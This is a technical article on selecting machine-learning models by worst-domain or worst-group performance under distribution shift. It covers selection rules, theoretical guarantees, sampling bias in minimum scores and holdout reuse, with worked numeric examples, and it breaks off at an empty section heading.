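# Selecting machine-learning models by worst-domain performance on held-out distribution shifts

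## Choosing a model when the test distribution is unknown

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer chooses which of several trained models to keep. The candidates can differ in architecture or in hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. They can also be checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different moments of a single training run. There are usually many candidates. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) tested ways of choosing among 64 combinations of six hyperparameters, and in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), each training run produced 51 checkpoints.

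Developers normally set aside some labelled examples before training, score every candidate model on this validation set and keep the one with the highest score. This works because the validation examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on, so each candidate's validation accuracy is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy in use. With enough examples, the candidate with the highest validation accuracy will also be the most accurate in use, or close to it.

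Models are often used on data from a different source than their training data. A hospital may install a tumour detector developed only on slides from other hospitals, or an ecologist may move the cameras to a new valley. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera site or one drawing style. The target is the unseen domain where the chosen model will be used. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue that choosing hyperparameters in this situation is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Any method for choosing them depends on an assumption about how the target relates to the training data. A selection rule uses validation scores to choose one candidate, and a source-only rule does so without any data from the target.

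### How a good validation score can point to a bad model

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in real applications. One contains tissue slides from five hospitals. Models with ordinary training reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a different hospital. Koh and colleagues caution that, in comparisons like this, part of the gap can arise because the slides from the other hospital are harder to classify.

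Distribution shift can undermine model selection when candidates lose different amounts of performance. If every candidate lost the same 23 points, their ranking would not change, and the best model on the ordinary validation set would still be the best choice. The clearest cause of unequal losses is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may stop doing so, or reverse, elsewhere.

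*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) includes an artificial dataset that isolates the effect. Each example is a signal with one low and one high frequency, and the model has to assign it to one of two classes. The low frequency matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases in the two training domains, but in only 10% in the target. The high frequency matches it in 75% of cases in all three. A model that takes the shortcut of relying on the low frequency would score 85% on held-out training-domain data and 10% on the target, while one that relies on the high frequency would score 75% on both. A developer who chose by accuracy on the held-out training-domain data would pick the shortcut model, which is 10 points better on that data but 65 points worse on the target.

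*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes correlation shift from diversity shift. Under correlation shift, the same features appear in the training and target domains, but their link to the label changes. Under diversity shift, the target domain has features that the training data lack, as when a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons has to classify sketches. A validation set from the training domains contains no information about those new features. Under correlation shift, it can be misleading, because very high accuracy in the training domains may be a sign that the model relies on features whose link to the label will change. For that reason, Ye and colleagues did not select models by training-domain accuracy on two of the three datasets where correlation shift dominates.

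### New domains and changed proportions

The choice of rule depends more on whether the test domains occur in the training data. Koh and colleagues treat the training and test data as weighted mixtures of domains and distinguish two kinds of shift. In domain generalization, none of the test domains occur in the training data, and the usual goal is a low average error across them. In subpopulation shift, all of the test domains occur in the training data but with different weights, and the usual goal is a low error on the worst domain.

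When subpopulations are known, it often helps to divide them further into groups that combine a class with an attribute. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its 4,795 training images fall into four groups, and the smallest, water birds on land, has 56. Ordinarily trained models classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average but only 60.0% in the worst group.

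The reason to aim at the worst group here, but at the average for new domains, is that the lowest group accuracy is a lower bound only when the groups stay the same and their proportions change. Accuracy on any mixture of known groups is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa and colleagues use the same fact in terms of loss, where the worst case over all possible mixtures is the worst single group. A new hospital is not a mixture of the old ones, so accuracy there can fall below the lowest score among them.

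Some problems involve both new domains and domains seen in training. For one satellite-image dataset, *WILDS* tests models on images from later years than the training data, so the years are new domains. It scores each model on the worst of several world regions, all of which appear in the training data.

### The selection rules

There are N candidates and K source domains. I(c) is candidate c's accuracy on held-out examples pooled from the domains it trained on. A(c, e) is the accuracy on source domain e of a model trained with c's settings on the other K − 1 source domains. G(c, g) is c's accuracy on the validation examples in group g. V(c) is its accuracy on a validation domain separate from both the training data and the target, and T(c) is its accuracy on labelled target examples.

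| Rule | Keep the c with the highest | Labelled data | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation | I(c) | Held-out examples from the source domains | N |
| Leave-one-domain-out, mean | (1/K) Σₑ A(c, e) | Two or more source domains, with domain labels | N × K, then 1 |
| Leave-one-domain-out, minimum | minₑ A(c, e) | The same | N × K, then 1 |
| Separate shifted validation set | V(c) | At least one further domain | N |
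| Worst-group accuracy | min over g of G(c, g) | Validation examples with group labels | N |
| Test-domain validation | T(c) | Examples from the target | N |

The counts apply when the candidates are hyperparameter settings or architectures. If the candidates are checkpoints from one run, any rule that can score them directly requires no further training.

**In-distribution validation** makes sense if the target resembles the sources. It takes little extra work and is common practice. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising human activities from body-worn sensors, reports that most studies in its field select models this way. If the developer pools the validation examples, a hospital with ten times as many slides as another gets ten times the weight. Liu and colleagues instead compute accuracy within each source domain and average the results, which can change which model is selected.

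**Leave-one-domain-out validation** is cross-validation with whole domains as the folds. For each candidate setting, the developer trains one model per source domain, leaving that domain out of training and scoring the model on it. The developer then retrains with the best settings on all the source domains. With 20 candidates and three source domains, this takes 61 training runs instead of 20. Ye and colleagues gave the extra training as one reason for using another method. The scores also apply to the settings rather than to any particular trained network. They cannot rank the checkpoints of a run trained on all the source domains, because no source domain is left to test them on.

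Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz justify the mean by assuming that source and target domains come from one population of domains and that the goal is expected accuracy over that population. Selecting by the minimum instead aims to make a candidate's worst-domain accuracy as high as possible. As a compromise, Zaveri tried a weighted score, (1 − λ) times the mean plus λ times the minimum, and in a later experiment the mean minus the standard deviation across domains.

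A **separate shifted validation set** avoids the repeated training that K-fold cross-validation requires. For the wildlife photographs in *WILDS*, the training, validation and test images come from different cameras. Images from the validation cameras are not used for training. The rule also works only to the extent that the shift from training to validation resembles the shift from training to target.

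**Worst-group accuracy** needs no extra runs, but it requires validation examples labeled with the attribute. When those labels are missing, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the accuracy of the worst class instead. Worst-domain validation, as Gagnon-Audet and colleagues use the term, scores each model on held-out examples from its training domains, so it belongs with worst-group accuracy rather than with the leave-one-domain-out minimum.

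The artificial signals described above show how much this difference can matter. Leaving out one training domain at a time gives the shortcut model scores of 90% and 80%, against 75% and 75% for the model that relies on the high frequency. The mean and the minimum both favour the shortcut, as in-distribution validation does, because the shortcut's strength differs between the two source domains but its direction does not. If we instead group the validation signals by label and low frequency, the shortcut model gets every signal wrong in the groups where the low frequency does not match the label, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The other model still scores about 75% in those groups if the two frequencies' errors are independent, so worst-group accuracy favours it.

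**Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, is the only rule in the table that uses target data. Researchers use it mostly to estimate how well the best available candidate could have done. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it in their DomainBed testbed but do not consider it a valid benchmarking method. They limit each algorithm to 20 evaluations on the target, one per hyperparameter setting, and evaluate only the final checkpoint. The result can be too optimistic because the choice uses target data, or too pessimistic because of the limit. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues add a variant for real-world data that uses source validation to pick the checkpoint within each run, then target validation to choose between runs.

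### Choosing by a worst case and training on one

The phrase "worst case" also appears in the names of training methods, and these do a different job. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over all n training examples as small as possible:

ERM: minimise over θ the value of (1/n) Σᵢ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for parameters that make the largest of the group losses as small as possible:

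Group DRO: minimise over θ the maximum over g of the average loss in group g

A selection rule is applied after training and changes no parameters, so it can only find the best model already among the candidates. The training objective and the selection rule are separate choices. A developer may train with ERM and select by worst-group accuracy, or train with group DRO and select by average accuracy.

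The selection rule still matters with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks with standard settings fit their training data almost perfectly, even in the smallest group, so group DRO had almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. One of their tests used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the rarest group is blond men. ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% test accuracy in the worst group. Group DRO did better only when the researchers kept the network from fitting the training data so closely, either by strongly penalizing large weights or by stopping training early.

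Penalty strength and stopping time are hyperparameters that the developer has to choose. For group DRO on CelebA, average test accuracy was 94.7% with standard settings, 93.5% with the strong penalty and 91.8% with early stopping. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, 86.7% and 88.3%, respectively. On these figures, a developer who trained for the worst group but selected by average accuracy would choose the standard settings, whose worst-group accuracy is 47.2 percentage points lower than with early stopping.

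### Three candidates and three winners

In this invented example, the rules lead to different choices. A developer has labelled scans from three hospitals and is choosing between three candidate settings. Each hospital column gives the accuracy on that hospital's scans after training on scans from the other two.

| Candidate | In-distribution | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Mean | Minimum |
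|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **94** | 80 | 78 | 50 | 69.3 | 50 |
| B | 91 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 68.0 | **66** |
| C | 92 | 74 | 75 | 62 | **70.3** | 62 |

In-distribution validation selects A, the mean selects C and the minimum selects B. Each choice suits a different situation. A is the right choice if the model will keep serving the same three hospitals in the same proportions. C is the better bet if the model will be used at many new hospitals and the total number of correct readings matters most, assuming that the three hospitals are a fair sample of the rest. B suits a developer who must avoid a very bad result at any single site. Its average accuracy is 2.3 points lower than C's, but its worst-hospital accuracy is four points higher. That worst score, 66, is the lowest from only three hospitals, and B could score lower at a fourth.

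Which model has the higher compromise score depends on λ, the weight given to the minimum. With equal weight on the mean and the minimum, B beats C by 67.0 to 66.2. With a quarter of the weight on the minimum, C beats B by 68.3 to 67.5. The ranking switches at a λ of about 0.37, and the data do not determine whether λ should be above or below that value.

A third goal is to avoid missing a much better candidate. Regret is the gap in target accuracy between the best candidate and the one the rule chose. Choosing A gives 16 points of regret if the next hospital behaves like hospital 3, and choosing B gives 10 if it behaves like hospital 1 or 2. C is never more than 6 points behind the best candidate, so a developer who wants to limit the largest regret would choose C, even though B has higher worst-hospital accuracy.

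## What theory says a source-only selection rule can guarantee

The scores in the hospital example were not enough to determine which candidate would do best at a fourth hospital. Liu and colleagues proved that no source-only rule can guarantee the best choice without assuming something about the target. Their result applies to any fixed source data and finite set of checkpoints in which two checkpoints, a and b, give different answers on at least one input x. If the target can be any distribution, no source-only rule is certain to pick, for every target, a checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that target.

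The proof uses two targets, each containing a single example. Both examples have the same input x, with the label that checkpoint a predicts in the first target and the label that checkpoint b predicts in the second. Checkpoint a scores 100% on the first target and zero on the second, and b does the reverse. Any other checkpoint gives one answer for x, so it can be right on at most one target. The source data are the same in both cases, so a deterministic rule picks the same checkpoint both times and is wrong at least once. A randomized rule can't guarantee a correct choice for both targets either, because its selection probabilities are the same in both cases and no checkpoint is right on both.

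The proof changes the correct label of x, but keeping labels fixed, as they are when a scan either shows a tumour or does not, helps only a little. Suppose a is right on one input where b is wrong, and b is right on another where a is wrong. Then a ranks higher on a target containing only the first input, and b ranks higher on a target containing only the second. One of the two is a safe choice on every target only if it is right wherever the other is right.

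The proposition does not establish how often a rule fails on the targets that developers actually meet, or how much accuracy it then loses. It covers only accuracy, not other measures such as the quality of a model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues give a condition under which the source ranking carries over to the target. They write each checkpoint's target accuracy as an increasing function of its source accuracy, plus a remainder specific to that checkpoint. A checkpoint that leads on the source also leads on the target if its lead, after applying the function, exceeds the largest difference between any two remainders. In the previous section's example with artificial signals, if the function leaves source accuracy unchanged, the remainder is −75 points for the shortcut model and 0 for the high-frequency model. A source lead of more than 75 points would therefore guarantee a lead on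 the target, but the shortcut model leads by only 10. A developer cannot check this condition in advance, because the remainders depend on the target.

### In-distribution validation needs a nearby target

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the target error of any model h in a class of two-way classifiers:

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ

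The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two models disagree can differ between source and target inputs. It is twice the largest such difference for any pair of models in the class. Unlabelled inputs from both domains are enough to estimate d. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined source and target error that any single model in the class achieves. When λ is large, no model in the class does well on both domains. Estimating λ requires target labels.

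Both d and λ are the same for every candidate, so the bound ranks candidates by source error alone, as in-distribution validation does. The bound also holds with source and target swapped, so each candidate's source and target errors differ by at most Δ = ½d + λ. The candidate with the lowest source error therefore has a target error at most 2Δ above that of the best candidate on the target. If Δ is 2 points, this regret is at most 4 points.

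For the artificial signals, Δ is far too large for the bound to be informative. If the class contains only the two models and their errors are independent, they disagree on 32.5% of the pooled source signals and 70% of the target signals, so ½d is 37.5 points. The high-frequency model errs on 25% of both the source and target signals, so λ is 50 points. The bound on the shortcut model's target error is therefore 15 + 37.5 + 50, or 102.5%, which any model would satisfy.

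### Averaging needs a common population of domains

In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) assume that source and target domains are drawn independently from one population, which is the usual assumption behind averaging performance across domains. They place no limit on how two domains may differ. They argue that validating on whole held-out domains then gives an unbiased estimate of expected error on a new domain, while validating on held-out examples from the training domains gives an optimistic one. With leave-one-domain-out validation, the estimate strictly applies to models trained on one domain fewer than the final model. The highest score among many candidates is also optimistic, even if each score is unbiased.

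Their main theorem concerns n training domains with m examples each. With confidence 1 − 2δ, every model in the class satisfies

expected error on a new domain ≤ average training error + 2R(mn) + 2R(n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2mn) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model class can fit random noise in a sample of the given size. More scans from the same hospitals shrink the terms in mn but not those in n. With three domains and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 2.35, while the largest possible error is 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains.

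The theorem therefore cannot certify a model trained on three hospitals, but it is more useful for comparing prediction on new domains with prediction on known ones. The extra complexity term gives a flexible model more room to overfit when it must work on new domains than when it must work on new examples from known domains. Li and colleagues conclude that the best model for new domains should be simpler, or more strongly regularised, than the best one for known domains. If so, in-distribution validation will tend to select models that are too complex for new domains.

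They also suggest that the mean can be useful to developers who care about bad domains. They start from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. With probability at least 1 − κ, the error on a new domain is at most the mean error plus √((1 − κ)/κ) times the standard deviation across domains. For example, a model with a mean error of 10% and a standard deviation of 5 points has at least a 90% chance of an error no higher than 25% on a new domain. The standard deviation is unknown, so they replace it with an upper limit that depends only on the bound on the mean. The resulting worst-case bound rises and falls with the average-case bound, so the same amount of regularisation minimises both.

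That argument compares bounds, and the substitution removes the variation in error that a worst-case rule is meant to detect. A second model with a mean error of 12% and a standard deviation of 2 points has a 90% limit of 18%. Cantelli's inequality ranks this steadier model ahead of the first, even though the first has a lower mean error.

### Worst-domain scoring needs the harmful shifts among the held-out domains

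*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) gives a simple case where selecting by average error favors the wrong model for a developer who needs acceptable results on every domain. One model has an error of 30% on every domain. Another has no errors on half of the domains and an error of 50% on the rest. The second model has the lower average error, 25%, despite doing badly on half of the domains. The lowest domain score would reveal this if at least one held-out domain came from that half.

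Three independent draws have a one-in-eight chance of missing the bad half of domains. If a harmful shift occurs in only 10% of domains, the chance that every held-out domain lacks it is 73% with three domains and 39% with nine. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem only if the target contains no groups beyond the labelled ones.

For a single model, there is a limit on how often the next domain will be worse than anything seen so far. Suppose the developer fixes the model before looking at any of N held-out domains. Suppose also that these domains and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Each of the N + 1 domains is then equally likely to be the one where the model does worst. So

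P(next domain is worse than all N held-out domains) ≤ 1/(N + 1)

This gives 25% for three held-out domains, 10% for nine and 5% for nineteen. Ties can only lower the probability. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) includes a proof that handles ties. The proof first breaks them at random, which makes every rank of the new score equally likely, and then shows that counting ties cautiously can only move the new score away from the extreme rank.

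Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, use the same reasoning to make prediction intervals for an entire new domain. Their split method trains a model on some domains, then finds how wide the intervals must be in each remaining domain to contain, say, 90% of the true values. With three remaining domains, the largest of the three widths has at least a 75% chance of being wide enough for a new domain. Raising that probability to 90% requires at least nine remaining domains, and with fewer the method cannot produce a finite width.

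The 1/(N + 1) argument limits how often a new low occurs but not how low it is. A model whose worst held-out accuracy was 66% could score 65% or 20% at the next hospital. Theorems that bound the worst case by the observed worst plus a gap need further assumptions. Exchangeability can also fail in ordinary situations, such as when the first hospitals to share data have the newest scanners or when successive years of satellite images follow a trend.

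### Choosing and retraining both break the guarantee

The argument holds only if the developer did not use the held-out domains to choose the model. Choosing by worst-domain accuracy favours candidates that happened to do well on those domains, so the held-out domains are no longer interchangeable with the next domain.

Suppose every candidate fails on half of all domains, independently of the others, and has one accuracy where it fails and a higher one where it succeeds. For one fixed candidate, the probability of succeeding on all three held-out domains and then failing on the next is one in sixteen, about 6%. With 20 candidates, there is a 93% probability that at least one succeeds on all three, and the worst-domain rule selects it. That candidate still fails on the next domain half the time. The probability that the selected model does worse on the next domain than on any of the three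 held-out domains is therefore about 47%, well above the 25% limit for a fixed model.

*Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (Liang, Zhu and Barber, 2024) studies the same problem with individual examples in place of domains. It considers a developer who picks the model with the narrowest prediction intervals and uses the same data to set the intervals' width. In an earlier bound that the paper reviews, the guaranteed coverage drops by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of log(number of models)/n, where n is the number of held-out examples. The drop is small with 20 models and thousands of examples, but if n counts independent domains and equals three, the bound guarantees almost no coverage.

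Using separate data to choose the model and to check it restores the guarantee. A developer with 20 domains could train on eight, choose on three and keep nine for the final check. The 10% limit would then apply to the chosen model. Three domains in total would be too few for this.

Retraining causes a different problem, because no general theorem guarantees that the final model, trained on all K domains, will do better than the models the developer scored, though most developers would expect it to. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, examine the corresponding procedure for individual examples, which measures errors with one example left out at a time and then centres the prediction interval on a model fitted to all of them. They construct a training algorithm that is always less accurate with n examples than with n − 1, so that the intervals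 never contain the true value, whatever coverage the developer chose.

That algorithm was designed to behave badly, and Barber and colleagues found that the procedure often works well in practice. The procedure needs stability, meaning that leaving out one example barely changes the model's predictions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that, with stability, slightly widening the intervals brings coverage close to the intended level. Stability is much harder to achieve for domains, since leaving out a hospital may remove a third of the data and the only scans from one type of machine.

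Duchi and colleagues avoid the stability assumption by using the predictions of all K leave-one-domain-out models. Their interval runs from below the lowest prediction to above the highest, which guarantees coverage but makes the intervals wider. In their experiments, the method gave smaller prediction sets than the split method when there were few training domains and larger ones when there were many. It does not certify the accuracy of a single retrained model.

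The 25% limit does not apply to candidate B in the hospital example, because B was selected from three settings and would then be retrained on data from all three hospitals.

### How many domains a worst-domain guarantee takes

A guarantee can account for selection among candidates if it covers all of them at once. Suppose a candidate passes a domain when its error there is below a threshold fixed in advance. A candidate that fails on more than a share γ of all domains has a probability of at most (1 − γ)^N of passing N independently drawn domains. With M candidates, the probability that any such candidate passes all N is at most M(1 − γ)^N.

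For a single candidate, 11 domains without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that it fails on at most a quarter of domains. For the winner among 20 candidates, it takes 21. Lowering the limit from a quarter to a tenth raises these numbers to 29 and 57. These numbers are larger than the 1/(N + 1) argument might suggest because that argument averages over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn, while these numbers limit the risk of having drawn an unusually easy set.

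Counting candidates does not work for a class with infinitely many models, such as all settings of a neural network's weights. Dwork and colleagues replace the count with the domain shattering dimension, D. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of splitting it into two parts, some model in the class has an error clearly below the threshold on every domain in one part and above it on every domain in the other. D is the size of the largest shattered set. When D is large, a model's success on some domains can be very weak evidence of success on the others.

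Their theorem concerns the model with the lowest worst-domain error on n independently drawn domains. With probability 1 − δ, the share of all domains on which its error exceeds the threshold is at most of the order of

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The theorem assumes that some model in the class stays below the threshold by a margin on every domain. The same paper includes a proof that no learning method can do much better in general, although that result uses a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter threshold. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it cannot be used to work out whether a given project needs 10 domains or 1,000.

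It does show how the requirement grows. Ignoring the logarithm, halving the share of failing domains takes about twice as many domains, whereas halving the sampling terms in the bound by Li and colleagues takes four times as many. D can grow with the complexity of the model class, up to a limit set by the margin and the VC dimension, a standard measure of that complexity. But D can be small even for a very complex class, and it is 1 if each model behaves similarly enough across all the domains.

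### With target inputs, covariate shift has a positive result

Much stronger guarantees are possible when only the mix of inputs changes. In covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, showed how to correct ordinary cross-validation in this case. Each validation example receives a weight equal to how common its input is in the target relative to the source:

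estimated target error = (1/n) Σⱼ [p_target(xⱼ) / p_source(xⱼ)] × loss(xⱼ, yⱼ; f₋ⱼ)

Here f₋ⱼ is the model trained without example j. Averaging over source data multiplies each weighted loss by p_source, which cancels the weight's denominator and leaves an average over the target. The result is an unbiased estimate of the target loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples, for any loss function, model or training method, provided that the weights are known and finite.

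Suppose 90% of the source images were taken by day and 10% at night, while the target is split evenly. Candidate A has an error of 2% by day and 30% at night, and candidate B has 6% and 10%. Ordinary validation gives A an error of 4.8% and B 6.4%, so it selects A. To match the target, daytime images need a weight of 0.5/0.9 and night images a weight of 0.5/0.1. The weighted errors are 16% for A and 8% for B, which are their true errors on the target.

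Sugiyama and colleagues compared weighted and ordinary cross-validation on an artificial regression problem with 150 training points and target inputs mostly at the edge of the training range. They used each method to choose one of 11 settings. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.077 with weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation. Choosing by the test error itself would have given 0.069. When they estimated the weights from 100 unlabelled target inputs, the results were only slightly worse.

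Weighted cross-validation is not a source-only rule, since the weights require target inputs or knowledge of their distribution. It also requires the source to include every kind of input found in the target. If the source has no night images, no weighting can make up for them. If it has very few, the estimate is unbiased but unreliable, and *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes that its variance has no upper limit. Suppose night images make up 1% of the source and half of the target, so that each needs a weight of 50. A validation set of 100 source images has a 37% chance of containing no night images, and the estimate then leaves out every error at night. In other samples, a few night errors make the estimate far too high. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) examines how this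 skew affects model selection in small samples.

A change in how the inputs relate to the labels is harder to notice, because the weights can look reasonable. In the artificial signals, the two frequencies indicate different classes more often in the target than in the source, so signals where they conflict receive larger weights. If the two frequencies' errors are independent, weighted validation estimates target accuracy at 74% for the shortcut model and 53% for the other model, but the true values are 10% and 75%. Weighting increases the shortcut model's apparent lead from 10 points to more than 21.

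*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested prediction intervals that use the same kind of weights. On five datasets whose targets lay outside the range of the source, the weighted method gave no finite interval for 98% of points. On two others, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the outcome had changed, as when an air-quality sensor calibrated before December stayed in use through the winter. The weights could not detect this change. Across all seven datasets, the benefit of tuning on source data was almost uncorrelated with the benefit under these severe shifts (0.04). Transfer cross-validation, a later method that also allows for changes in the relation between inputs and labels, needs labelled examples from the target.

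## Sampling noise in worst-domain and worst-group scores

The guarantees above mostly treat a candidate's accuracy on each held-out domain as known. In practice, a developer estimates accuracy on each domain or group from a limited number of labelled examples. If the true accuracy is p, the score on n validation examples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 80% and n = 100, this is 4 percentage points, so about one score in three will be off by more than 4 points.

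### The lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a candidate model has a true accuracy of 80% in each of four groups, with 100 validation examples per group. The mean of the four scores is 80% on average, with a standard error of 2 points. The lowest of the four is 75.9% on average, because taking the minimum selects the group whose score falls furthest below its true accuracy through sampling error. The expected minimum drops to 73.5% with 12 such groups and 70.6% with 64, although the model's true accuracy is still 80% in every group.

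For k equally accurate groups, and treating the scores as normally distributed,

expected minimum = p − cₖ × standard error

where cₖ is the average of the largest of k random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four groups, 1.63 for 12 and 2.34 for 64. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, use √(2 ln k) for this factor. That is a reasonable approximation only when k is very large. For four groups it would put the expected minimum at 73.3%. They also point out that with more groups it becomes more likely that one of them really is harder than the rest. A low minimum can come from either cause, and the score alone does not reveal which.

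The minimum also varies more from sample to sample than the mean does. In the example with four groups, the minimum has a standard deviation of 2.8 points and the mean has one of 2.0. With 12 groups, the standard deviations are 2.3 and 1.2. If one group is far worse than the others, the minimum is that group's score, so it has no bias but still has that group's full standard error.

This bias can change which candidate is chosen because its size depends on how a candidate's errors are spread across groups. The candidate above has 80% accuracy in all four groups. A second candidate, with 78% in one group and 95% in the other three, has lower true worst-group accuracy, but its expected worst-group score is 78%, against 75.9% for the first. If the two candidates' errors are independent, the worst-group rule wrongly picks the second about two times in three.

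### The winner's score is usually too high

Choosing the highest of many scores adds an upward bias. If 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80% in a single group of 100 examples, and their errors are independent, the best score will average 87.5%. If each candidate is instead scored by its lowest accuracy across four such groups, the downward bias from taking the lowest partly cancels the upward bias from choosing the best candidate. One candidate's worst-group score then averages 75.9%, the best of 20 averages 80.8%, and the best of 100 averages 82.3%. The selected candidate's score can therefore be close to its true accuracy only because the two biases happen to offset each other.

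Real candidates tend to get many of the same validation examples wrong, so comparisons between them are more reliable than these figures imply. If one of two equally accurate candidates is right and the other wrong on only 10 of 100 examples, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 if their errors were independent.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) showed that this selection effect can worsen the chosen model as well as inflate its score. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples and tuned a classifier on each by four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the search started to fit noise in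 the sample.

Tuning more hyperparameters makes it easier to overfit the cross-validation criterion. Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that has one scale setting for all input features with a version that has a separate setting for each feature. The second version includes the first as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. On a benchmark with 13 features, the second version lowered the cross-validation criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%. It was significantly better than the first on only one of 13 benchmarks.

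They also found that tuning two hyperparameters once on all the data, then cross-validating with those settings fixed, underestimated the error on all 13 benchmarks, by up to 1.19 points. Repeating the tuning inside each fold avoids this bias.

Their explanation also applies to choosing between a mean and a minimum. A selection criterion needs to have its best value near the truly best candidate, even if its estimates of performance are biased. A biased criterion with little noise can do this more reliably than an unbiased but noisy one. The mean over groups doesn't measure worst-group performance, but when groups are small, it may still find the better candidate for a developer who cares about the worst group.

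### A bound for a fixed list of checkpoints

Liu and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent values can stray from its expected value, to bound the error from choosing among T checkpoints. There are E source domains, and domain e has nₑ validation examples. With probability at least 1 − α, every checkpoint's score, averaged equally over the domains, is within r points of its true value, where

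r = 100 × √[ (ln(2T/α) / 2E²) × Σₑ 1/nₑ ]

The checkpoint with the highest score is then at most 2r points worse than the truly best one on the source domains. With 51 checkpoints and three domains of 100 validation examples each, r is 11.3 points at 95% confidence, and 2r is 22.5. With 1,000 examples per domain, 2r falls to 7.1. The number of checkpoints matters much less, since r is still 7.8 points for a single checkpoint with 100 examples per domain.

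This bound is for the mean, but Liu and colleagues also give a version with unequal weights. Putting all the weight on one domain at a time extends that version to the minimum. Each of the three domain scores must then be accurate for all 51 checkpoints, which raises r to 20.9 points and 2r to 41.8. The actual loss will usually be much smaller, because the bound must hold for any true accuracy and does not use the similarity between checkpoints.

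The bound requires a list of candidates that does not depend on the validation data. Saving 51 checkpoints at fixed steps meets this condition. Choosing new settings based on the validation scores of earlier ones violates it, because the later candidates then depend on how the earlier ones scored on that sample.

How much this matters depends on how much the developer learns from the scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings and then 20 more, and the second batch depends only on which of the first 20 scored best. There are 20 possible second batches, so the bound has to cover 420 possible candidates instead of 40. In the example with three domains, that raises r only from 11.1 to 12.7 points. If the developer reacts to every score over many rounds, the number of possible candidates soon grows so large that the bound is useless.

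### Reusing validation data safely

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, and put half of them in a holdout set. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50% because the features carried no information about the labels.

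Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the developer's access to the holdout set by comparing each candidate's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, though its reported accuracies could be off by up to about 4 points.

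The method can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them use up the budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives the limit as a number of "bad" hypotheses that grows with the square of the holdout size. With the theorem's constants, however, guaranteeing answers to 100 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, on a budget of 10, takes about 14 million holdout examples. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 415 for a fixed list of 100 candidates. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with 10,000 holdout examples and much less noise than the proof requires.

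This method is poorly suited to worst-group selection. The developer needs an answer for every candidate on every group, and the added noise does the most harm in small groups. A candidate that fits a rare group's training examples almost perfectly but does badly on new ones also uses up part of the budget each time the developer checks it on that group.

### Tuning by the worst group with little data

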